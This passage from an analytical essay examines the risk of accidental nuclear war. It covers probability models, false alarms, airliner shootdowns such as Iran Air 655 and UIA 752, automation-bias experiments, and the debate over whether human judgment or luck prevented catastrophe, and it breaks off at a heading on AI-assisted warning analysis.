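Barrett and colleagues tried to include what Wallace and colleagues had left out. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a mistaken launch, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. They put the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis at 0 to 6%, most likely 2%, and its length at 13 to 30 days. They used NORAD's false-alarm figures from 1977 to 1983 and applied them to Russia as well. They also assumed that leaders would require warnings from two types of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis.

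| Assumption | Mean yearly chance of inadvertent war | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm even in calm periods | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

These figures come from the preprint of June 2013. Their wide ranges reflect the uncertainty, but even the ranges depend on some weak inputs. One is the probability that a leader decides to launch, for which there is almost no evidence. The model's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) treats the Norwegian rocket as the only case in which a false alarm reached a leader in a calm period. That one case, which did not lead to a launch, gives an average launch probability of one third. For a crisis there are no cases, and the average is one half. Both numbers come from a statistical rule for situations with little data, not from anything known about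 presidents.

If Podvig is right that the Norwegian alarm never reached Yeltsin, the calm-period figure would also rise to one half. Removing that alarm from the record would make leaders look more likely to launch, but it would also make alarms look less likely to reach them. Podvig's evidence that Soviet planners expected to ride out an attack suggests a lower risk than the model gives. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but warn that the total could still be too low because the model omits many ways the system could fail.

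Other estimates are similar. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or about 1% a year if the risk was constant. His figure includes wars that grow out of a crisis or a conventional conflict. Barrett and colleagues also cite the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for all kinds of US-Russian nuclear war. This only weakly confirms their own result, because they took their crisis rates from Hellman's work. They also calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war are enough to reject only estimates above 8% a year.

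Later work has been more cautious about giving a single number. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) set out 14 routes to nuclear war and collected 60 historical incidents, but did not estimate a probability. A report by the research organisation RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

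The models are more useful for comparing remedies, because many of the doubtful inputs affect both remedies being compared. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could convince the other that it was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would lower it to 0.5%. In the model, moving the submarines lowers the risk more because it gives officers time to resolve an alarm before leaders have to decide.

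## When people act on a wrong warning

Any estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war has to assume how often people will act on a false warning. The four famous alarms provide little evidence, since nobody launched a missile in response to any of them. A mistaken Soviet alert order and several shootdowns of aircraft provide better evidence because people did act in those cases. Experiments help explain these cases, though most used volunteers who had never worked at a warning centre.

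### The division that went on alert

About thirty Soviet command centres received the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, and only one, at a missile division, obeyed it. Podvig writes that the order apparently went to every level of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central command post through the missile armies to the divisions.

Podvig's source for the incident is a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on command systems. Yarynich calls the order a "preliminary command", which makes the incident sound much worse than it was. Podvig explains that Yarynich used the term differently, to mean an order to raise readiness, the kind the General Staff would send in a crisis. This order did not make the launch system able to carry a launch order.

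Twenty-nine correct judgments out of thirty would be a success rate of 97%, but the 29 may not have been independent. Podvig does not report what made the officers doubt the order. If they telephoned a common superior, they may all have repeated one person's opinion. The division that obeyed was the only one that followed the standard procedure.

If each of the thirty centres independently had a one-in-thirty chance of obeying the order, at least one would obey about 64% of the time, so even a 97% chance that any one centre would not obey is not very reassuring. The mistake did little harm because the order could only raise the alert level.

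### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked many aircraft at once and displayed them to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two higher-ranking officers, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments.

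| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A code of the type civil aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Vertical movement | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Altitude at missile launch | About 12,950 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Speed at missile launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3.4 miles from the centre line | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

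Iran Air Flight 655 was a scheduled flight to Dubai, but it left 27 minutes late from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian F-14s had recently moved to the same airport.

The mistaken identification apparently began with a genuine signal from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and queried its identity. His equipment did not track the airliner automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it kept receiving replies from the area around the airport. Fogarty concluded that the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The signal's code matched one that Iranian F-14s had used. The operator announced an F-14, and most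 of the crew accepted his identification although the signal never appeared again.

In the last minute, a sailor who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending, while his console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the sailor may have called out only the aircraft's range, which others took for its altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers on his display. The range was falling from 15 miles to 9 while the altitude was around 12,000 feet, so a listener could easily have mistaken the range for an altitude in thousands of feet.

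The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console. He told the inquiry that he had worked with these people, knew they were reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled anything, because an attacker could also climb, fly in a civil corridor and transmit a civil code. Each of those clues was weak on its own, but together they fit an ordinary airliner, and airliners were common over the Gulf. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that month, whereas the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February.

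Crist's view is more convincing. The gun battle did make an attack more likely, since Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar clash in April. But Fogarty's report itself calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. The captain had also planned to fire at 20 miles and then held back because he had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He was still weighing evidence, so a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might well have made him wait longer.

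Fogarty estimated that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Crist thought the real decision window was less than a minute. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute and was ten miles away when the first missile launched, so the captain could not have waited much longer without letting a real attacker come very close.

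More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the altitude, which would have taken a few seconds. The crew used much of the available time to repeat radio warnings. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and he was using his own display to follow the gunboats. Fogarty and Crowe recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens.

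The captain of another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, had the same few minutes and judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, partly because it would not pass close by and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two members of his crew remembered identifying it as an airliner carrying pilgrims to Mecca, but the officer they said they told did not remember hearing this. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said, correctly, that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the Sides had an easier judgment to make because his crew was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

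### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from their ship's system. In March 2003, during the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait acted on wrong information from its system and shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board.

According to the summary Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were broad because they had to cover many different types, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The Patriot's crew believed a missile was coming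 straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training focused more on general types of threat than on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew was working largely on its own and lacked a wider picture of friendly aircraft nearby.

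More time would therefore have helped the Patriot crew even if they had understood the computer's criteria no better. A better picture of the airspace could have helped them within the original minute.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces, and it expected the United States to strike back. It had put its air defences on their highest alert but left the airspace over Tehran open to civil flights.

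The unit was a Tor-M1, a mobile launcher with its own radar. Iran's *Factual Report* says the crew failed to align the system correctly with north after moving it to a new position, so every object on its display appeared in the wrong direction. It puts the error at 107 degrees, while the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) uses Iran's later figure of 105. Either error would have made an aircraft leaving the airport, which was southeast of the unit, appear to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

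The unit had orders not to fire without permission from a coordination centre. Janes (2020), summarising Iran's findings, reports that the crew tried to tell the centre about the target within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the centre did not receive the message. The centre had cleared the Ukrainian flight for take-off four minutes earlier, so it might have recognised the aircraft and the alignment error. The operator fired without receiving an answer.

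According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft began its take-off run at 06:11 and the operator fired the first missile shortly before 06:15, which gave him less than four minutes. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said publicly that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The operator may have seen his situation that way, but he fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first, according to DW, apparently because the target was still on the same course. The same Iranian inquiry found that he could have identified the aircraft as an airliner even with the wrong bearing.

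Canadian investigators thought the misalignment was likely and knew of nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, but they objected to Iran treating his errors as the whole explanation. The Government of Canada counted nine flights that left the airport before the Ukrainian one that day, four of them after the unit reportedly moved at 04:54. Those four should also have appeared in the wrong place, and the unit's commanders should have noticed.

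This criticism depends partly on how long the unit had been operating. Iran claimed that it was on standby until five minutes before the Ukrainian flight took off, in which case its crew would not have tracked the earlier flights. The Canadians found this implausible during such a high alert and concluded that the unit had probably been operating for most of the night. They had access to classified intelligence, but only Iran had full access to the witnesses and the crash site. Canada was also seeking compensation from Iran. Even if Iran's claim is true, its officers had put a newly moved radar into service beside an open airport without making sure it was pointing the right way.

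The coordination centre already had the one piece of information the operator needed. Waiting would have helped if the message had then got through. If the connection had stayed down, he would have had to recognise the target as an airliner from its size, speed and path, or obey the order to hold fire.

### When nobody answers

In all three shootdowns, the crew asked a question, heard nothing and went on to fire.

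| Case | What went unanswered | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Nine radio warnings to the aircraft | The pilots were busy with take-off and air traffic control and probably were not listening to the emergency frequency |
| British Tornado | An electronic request for identification | A fault in the aircraft's equipment |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752 | A message to the coordination centre | The centre never received it |

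The crew of the Vincennes sent five of the nine warnings on a military frequency, which an airliner would not normally monitor. Some warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and Fogarty found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. An airline pilot who heard one could reasonably have thought it was meant for another aircraft.

At NORAD in November 1979, officers could check that the sensors that had detected no missiles were working. The crew of the Vincennes could not check whether the airliner's pilots had heard them, and the Patriot crew could not inspect the Tornado's transponder. By Bayes' rule, a missing reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if a friendly one would almost certainly have answered. In Tehran, the missing reply was not evidence about the aircraft, because the message had gone to the operator's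 own side.

A closer look does not always correct the error. Before Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on 1 September 1983, a fighter pilot followed the airliner and reported its flashing lights. According to Chatham House, ground controllers had earlier been tracking an American reconnaissance plane, also with four engines, and confused the two when their paths crossed on radar. A spy plane would have had little reason to show flashing lights, but the controllers had already decided what they were tracking, and the pilot's report raised no alarm.

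All these air-defence crews could expect that, if they waited, they would be attacked or an intruder would escape. A satellite operator at Serpukhov-15 or a duty officer at NORAD had no weapon to fire and reported to people who would examine the warning again. The crews are therefore a poor guide to how often a nuclear warning centre would cause a launch, but a better one to how trained military personnel judge ambiguous evidence when they expect an attack.

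### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by giving 80 students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but sometimes wrong.

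The experiment distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine does not flag it. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. In a commission error, people follow a machine's wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. Students using the computer did this about 65% of the time, despite having learned that the gauges were reliable.

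Experienced professionals also act on false warnings. In a related simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire and shut it down, although the other instruments showed no sign of a fire. Many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there, much as some of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that never happened. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes.

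The Patriot crew's decision fits the definition of a commission error, but the Vincennes crew made nearly the opposite mistake by believing one another over the machine. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Advice to trust machines less would have been useful at the Patriot battery but harmful on the Vincennes. In Tehran the operator apparently trusted his display, but the underlying mistake was the crew's, made when they set up the radar.

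*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested a task closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. A short introductory course on a new warning system could therefore leave officers too confident in it.

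In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had volunteers decide whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, which made their decisions considerably less accurate. Because the robot's responses were random, giving its opinion any weight over their own first impression could only do harm. A real adviser that was usually right would deserve some deference, but it would be hard to know when to withhold it.

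### What time pressure adds

An experiment can isolate the effect of haste, which in the shootdowns cannot be separated from the effects of fear, noise and bad information. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment.

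Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse, because the experts moved further towards the wrong answer. The experiment was small, and the time pressure on a pathologist differs from that of an incoming missile. Still, the result suggests that extra minutes might reduce the size of such errors without preventing them. It is also consistent with the Vincennes case, where the crew decided the aircraft was an F-14 several minutes before the captain fired and treated that as established for the remaining time.

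Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt have studied the president's role as the last person to receive a warning. In their virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, the participant plays the American president, receives news of a Russian missile attack, and has about 15 minutes to choose from a set of prepared options while advisers press for a decision.

The simulation shows how people behave when they have to learn unfamiliar procedures and choose among them at the same time. It is better suited to studying the decision to retaliate than the detection of a false alarm, which was Petrov's problem, because a president does not examine the raw sensor data and relies on advisers to judge its reliability. It is also a reasonable test of inexperience, since a new president may have practised the procedure very little. However, volunteers know that nobody will die, and they might launch out of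 curiosity or refuse on principle.

### Students, pilots and warning crews

Volunteers differ from warning crews most in how reliable they expect the machine to be. The students in the 1999 experiment learned to depend on a computer that was nearly always right, while for nuclear warning officers almost every alarm has been false. Officers who distrust their equipment, as Petrov did, are probably less likely than the students to accept a false alarm and more likely to dismiss a real one.

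This protection could weaken if the equipment improved. A system that had raised no false alarm for twenty years would deserve more trust than Oko did in 1983, but its operators would have had less practice in catching its mistakes, which would make them more like the students.

Warning crews also work in teams, but a second person does not always provide an independent judgment. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two people working together made as many automation errors as one person alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. On the Vincennes, several people repeated the report that the aircraft was descending, and the inquiry could not establish whether they had concluded this independently. A second officer helps more when he has different data to compare, as at NORAD's linked command posts.

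Stress is harder to reproduce. The Vincennes was heeling sharply in a high-speed turn while its guns fired and equipment fell around the crew, and the sailor reporting the descent ended up shouting. Crist recommended that the Navy build measures of stress into its battle simulations. A nuclear warning centre is physically much calmer, but its officers may believe that their families have half an hour to live, and researchers cannot ethically make volunteers believe that.

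Experiments with students and volunteers are most useful for finding which mistakes people make and which changes reduce them. They cannot provide the probability of a mistaken launch, which models of accidental war require. A more realistic test would use serving warning officers on ordinary shifts, with realistic simulated attacks hidden among many false alarms and no connection to real forces. Armed forces could run such a test during routine exercises, though they would probably keep the results secret.

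## Whether the record shows a reliable safeguard or good luck

No false alarm has led to a nuclear war. American officials took this as evidence that human judgment is a reliable safeguard. Critics reply that the alarms were fairly easy to reject, that conditions were favourable, and that luck played a considerable part in some outcomes.

### The official argument

Harold Brown made the official case in the November 1979 memo that Odom forwarded, telling Carter that the warning system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way" and that its design let people override computer mistakes. In summarizing this for Carter, Brzezinski wrote that Brown thought the system had been "vindicated". Brown went further after the June 1980 alarms. In a memo quoted by Time, he conceded that the automated equipment might occasionally mislead people, but said there was "no chance" that anyone would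 take an irretrievable step because of it. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the system as a whole had worked properly, because people had recognized the electronics' errors.

The argument has four steps:

1. Warning machines have raised false alarms and will raise more.
2. People recognised every false alarm before anyone did anything irreversible.
3. They managed this because of their training, their procedures and their separate sources of data, all of which will still be there next time.
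4. Human judgment will therefore catch future false alarms too.

This argument is better than critics sometimes allow. It doesn't depend on the machines being reliable, and the senators predicted more false alerts. It also offers an explanation for the good record. In November 1979 the computers displayed almost exactly the attack that planners feared most, but officers rejected it within minutes because they could check the sensors.

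The official conclusions differ in scope. Hart and Goldwater's statement that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war covered only the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980. Past cases could not support Brown's "no chance", which applied to every future alarm. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who put the chance of an ICBM launch without the president's authorisation "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". He may well have been right, but his estimate doesn't cover a launch authorised by a president who believed a false alarm.

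### Which cases are missing

The claim that people caught every false alarm depends on knowing about all of them. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012, when the National Security Archive published a memo that mentioned it. False warnings during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis also remained almost unknown for many years. NORAD kept no records of errors by its own equipment before June 1980, and Bruce Blair reported that warning failures continued afterwards without setting off alerts. Podvig describes documentary evidence of Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent".

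Official lists of other nuclear incidents have similar gaps. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist, argues that the Pentagon's count of 32 serious weapons accidents leaves out important events.

The missing cases don't necessarily support the critics. An alarm that an officer dismissed in one minute and then forgot would be another success for the safeguard. Cases in which officers believed a warning for a long time would count against it, and officers would have the most reason to hide those. Podvig is confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, which is somewhat reassuring, although many of his sources had reputations to protect.

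The record has another gap that archives cannot fill, because if a false alarm had caused an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that scholarship on nuclear weapons has this kind of "survivability bias."

Survival is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the yearly chance of war by false alarm is either 1% or 0.1%, and we initially consider these equally likely. The chance of 40 years without such a war is 67% at the higher risk and 96% at the lower. Forty years without one should therefore reduce our belief in the higher risk from 50% to about 41%.

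Even this small update seems justified, although some people reject it because survivors can only ever observe survival. A single missile fired by mistake, or a war that spared some regions, would have left plenty of people to record it. The absence of these smaller disasters is therefore evidence, though it is weaker evidence about a failure that would destroy everything at once.

### How little a clean record proves

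Let *q* be the chance that people fail to stop a false alarm from causing an irreversible step. If every alarm carries the same risk and none affects the others, the chance of *n* alarms without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

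| Alarms without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 147 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With only the four famous alarms to go on, we could not rule out that people fail about half the time. NORAD held 147 conferences on possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. Even with no mistakes in any of them, we could not rule out a 2% failure rate, which would mean about two disasters a year at that pace. This longer record is therefore far from reassuring by itself. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000, NORAD would have needed about 300 years of such conferences without a mistake.

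These are upper limits, and nobody seriously believes that warning officers fail half the time. But that confidence has to come from knowing how the safeguard works, because the number of successes isn't enough to justify it. Soviet designers faced the same difficulty when they required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They could design for that standard, but no operating record could confirm that they had met it.

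The alarms were not independent either, and they did not all carry the same risk. The same circuit caused both June 1980 alarms, so officers had practice before the second. The four famous cases involved two countries with different equipment and rules, and most of NORAD's 147 conferences were probably easy to resolve. If 143 of them were too easy to get wrong, only the other four count as evidence, and the limit goes back to 53%. However, the repairs made after 1980 may have lowered the failure rate below anything the older cases suggest.

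Defenders of the safeguard reasonably reply that a false alarm has to get past several groups of people before it causes a launch. Suppose three such layers each wrongly accept one false alarm in 20. If they fail independently, all three will accept the same false alarm only once in 8,000. About 60 trials of each layer without an error would support the one-in-20 figure, which is far more practical than waiting for thousands of alarms.

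There is evidence that single layers have failed. Fighters took off in November 1979, and one Soviet missile division obeyed the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s. In both cases the error went no further, as defenders of the system would expect. Their argument is weakest in assuming that the layers fail independently. In a severe crisis, the duty officer, the commander and the president would all be expecting an attack, so the same fear could make them all less sceptical at once.

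### Whether the alarms were hard tests

In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors were working and there was no acute crisis. The chance of a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment, which worried Scott Sagan, can be roughly estimated.

If the satellites detect one launch a day and each missile flies for half an hour, a half-hour false alarm will overlap with a flight about 4% of the time. At 2.7 middle-level alarms a year, an overlap would happen about once every nine years.

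Most of these overlaps would probably cause little trouble. One real launch could not account for the 1,400 missiles on NORAD's display in November 1979. But the alarm of 3 June 1980 began with two submarine-launched missiles on SAC's screen. If the Kuril launches had come then instead of 11 weeks earlier, the satellites would have detected real missiles, and officers would have had to wait for tracking data to learn that those missiles were heading elsewhere.

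One false alarm occurred at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, retells it from Sagan's research. On 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, Florida. The operators had become confused when a satellite came over the horizon while a test tape was simulating a Cuban launch. They received no notice of the satellite because the facility that normally provided it had been reassigned to watch for a Soviet missile test.

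Nobody retaliated, which is the best evidence that the safeguard can work in a crisis. But this is only one case, involving a false report of a single missile, and it happened 17 years before the United States added launch on warning to its war plan.

Another event that week is less comforting. On 25 October, a guard at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, later found to be a bear, and raised the alarm across the region. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signalling that war had begun. Pilots started their engines and headed for take-off, until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The pilots were doing what they had trained to do and had no sensor data to check, so the outcome depended on someone reaching the runway in time.

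Recent research also gives some reason to doubt that good judgment in calm periods would carry over to a crisis. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Warning officers may be more inclined to doubt an alarm, since nearly all of theirs are false, but the leaders they would call lack that experience. However, two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments.

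### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The dispute over the official argument is part of a wider debate about whether people can run dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to step in. By "normal" Perrow meant that accidents come from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

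The Moorestown alarm is a good example of complexity. The tape, the satellite and the reassigned facility were each harmless on their own, and no one would have thought to test all three together. How tightly a warning system is coupled depends largely on policy. Launch on warning leaves almost no slack between an alarm and a launch, whereas a plan to ride out an attack leaves a lot.

Perrow also thought that these two properties make conflicting demands on an organisation. People on the spot need to be free to improvise when faults are unforeseen, but they must follow procedure strictly when processes move fast. Hart and Goldwater faced the same problem when they asked how much controllers should rely on checklists rather than judgment.

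A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, developed what became known as high reliability theory by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. According to the theory, an organisation can be very safe if its leaders put safety first, it has backups for people and equipment, it trains staff to act on their own judgment, and it learns from mistakes.

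NORAD met these conditions only in part. The direct sensor lines worked well as backups, and its officers were willing to doubt their screens. The leadership's priorities were less impressive. Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules as payroll machines. NORAD conceived its system in 1968 but did not bring it into service until 1979. The senators thought such delays guaranteed obsolescence.

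Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces. According to Katzenstein, he found strong evidence for each but sided with Perrow, because military organisations resisted learning from their mistakes. In the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual instead of faults in the organisation, and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

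The history of test data supports him. Simulated launches helped cause false alarms in 1962 and 1979, and test data was mistaken for real data twice more in March 1980, despite Brown's new rule for the test computer. The rule covered only one of the routes by which test data could reach the live system.

NORAD did learn more after June 1980. Officials approved its separate test facility in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and engineers checked the wiring of more than 400 circuits. This counts in favour of high reliability theory, but the changes required public embarrassment and a Senate investigation. Other nuclear organisations may be able to avoid such pressure by keeping their alarms secret. Podvig concludes that it is impossible to tell from the Soviet and Russian record whether the institutions learned anything.

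Perrow's theory doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so decades without one can never refute it. The same event can also seem to support either side. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its nuclear bombs failed. The fourth held, which looks like a success for redundancy, but Katzenstein reports that the same type of switch failed more than 20 times over the next 20 years.

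### How much was luck

Pelopidas thinks scholars have neglected luck because it is awkward for anyone who believes that nuclear risks are manageable. Kalanyos (2025) builds on his work in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, defining luck as something unplanned that prevents a disaster after safety procedures have missed the danger.

By that definition, luck played a different part in each of the famous alarms.

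| Alarm | Help that came from the design | Help that came by chance |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Direct lines from working sensors | The error arose at NORAD, where those lines could expose it |
| June 1980 | Direct lines from working sensors | The faulty circuit sent different numbers to different posts |
| September 1983 | A satellite picture that operators could examine | The false count was only five, and a software specialist was on duty |
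| January 1995 | Radar tracking, and satellites watching the American missile fields | The rocket was heading away from Russia, and relations were fairly good |

The American alarms are the best evidence for a reliable safeguard. Officers at several posts reached the same conclusion from checks the designers had provided, and they could have done so without the lucky details. Chance mattered more in 1983, when the designers' check was weak and Petrov would have lost his best-known reason for doubt if the system had falsely reported more missiles. It is also uncertain whether his judgment was decisive.

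Luck's role is easy to overstate, since almost any event could have gone differently. Sagan wrote that luck had played a part in the Cuban missile crisis, but Kalanyos notes that he did not want to exaggerate it. Some insiders have been less reserved. George Lee Butler, the last commander of SAC, acknowledged the role of luck in nuclear crises, as did Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, eventually, after arguing against it for years. Both knew the system well, but they had no better way than anyone else to measure how lucky they had been.

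Pelopidas's case is most convincing as a warning about overconfidence. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that believing nuclear weapons are controllable is itself dangerous. Leaders who think skill saved them may accept similar risks again. Kalanyos suggests that leaders who think they were lucky may become more cautious, although this is a hypothesis and other biases could prevent it.

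### Whether the near misses are exaggerated

The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais rejects the idea that luck has prevented nuclear war. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been prudent and that the incidents were less close to disaster than many writers claim.

He has a point about how people tell these stories. Podvig also thinks the danger of the 1983 alarm has been somewhat exaggerated, yet dramatic versions persist even in recent scholarship. Katzenstein (2025) writes that Petrov did not report the launches to his superiors, and that Yeltsin received his briefcase with instructions for a nuclear strike. The testimony of Petrov's commanding officer counts against the first claim, and Podvig's research counts against the second. IPS (2026) still listed the Petrov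 incident among the moments when only "human intervention or sheer luck" had prevented nuclear war, in its May coverage of an event on close calls at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference.

But new evidence can also make an old crisis look worse. McNamara learned in 1992 that 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba during the missile crisis, not the 10,000 he had assumed. They also had short-range nuclear weapons, which the local commander had controlled for several days. McNamara said that an American invasion would almost certainly have started a nuclear war. Anyone who had judged the danger from the American files alone would have underestimated it. Tertrais's count is therefore useful for correcting the legends, but less reliable for incidents where the other side's records are still closed.

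Chatham House takes nearly the opposite view to Tertrais, arguing that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Both credit people with good judgment, so they disagree mainly about whether someone else in the same post would have done as well. Another officer probably would have during the NORAD alarms, because many officers independently had reason to doubt the data, but nobody can say whether the same is true of 1983. Even the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, a critique of nuclear alarmism, concedes that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war".

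The conditions that helped in the past may also be weakening. Podvig credits the good Soviet record largely to a policy of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, to the expectation that war would come only after a long crisis, and to operators' distrust of unreliable equipment. Russia's doctrine now mentions launch on warning, and he considers hostility between Russia and the United States more intense than at any time since 1962. He sees some evidence that the danger has made both sides more careful, but he thinks a catastrophic misunderstanding is more likely than it has been for decades.

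The American and Soviet record is an even poorer guide to newer nuclear powers. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) points out that many of their leaders face few constraints from institutions or public opinion, so overconfidence and other biases can affect their decisions more directly. In such a government, fewer people may be able to tell the leader that he or she is wrong before a false alarm leads to a launch.

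## What machine analysis of warnings would change

Computers were already analysing missile warnings at the time of the four famous alarms. At Serpukhov-15, a computer classified the signals, rated their reliability and passed the alarm up the chain of command without waiting for Petrov's opinion. Armed forces now want to add artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that learns from many examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Its supporters expect it to give leaders more time. It could probably save a few minutes in a real attack and reject some false alarms much faster. But skipping independent confirmation would save the most time, and that would make a mistaken launch more likely.

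### What the nuclear powers say they are doing

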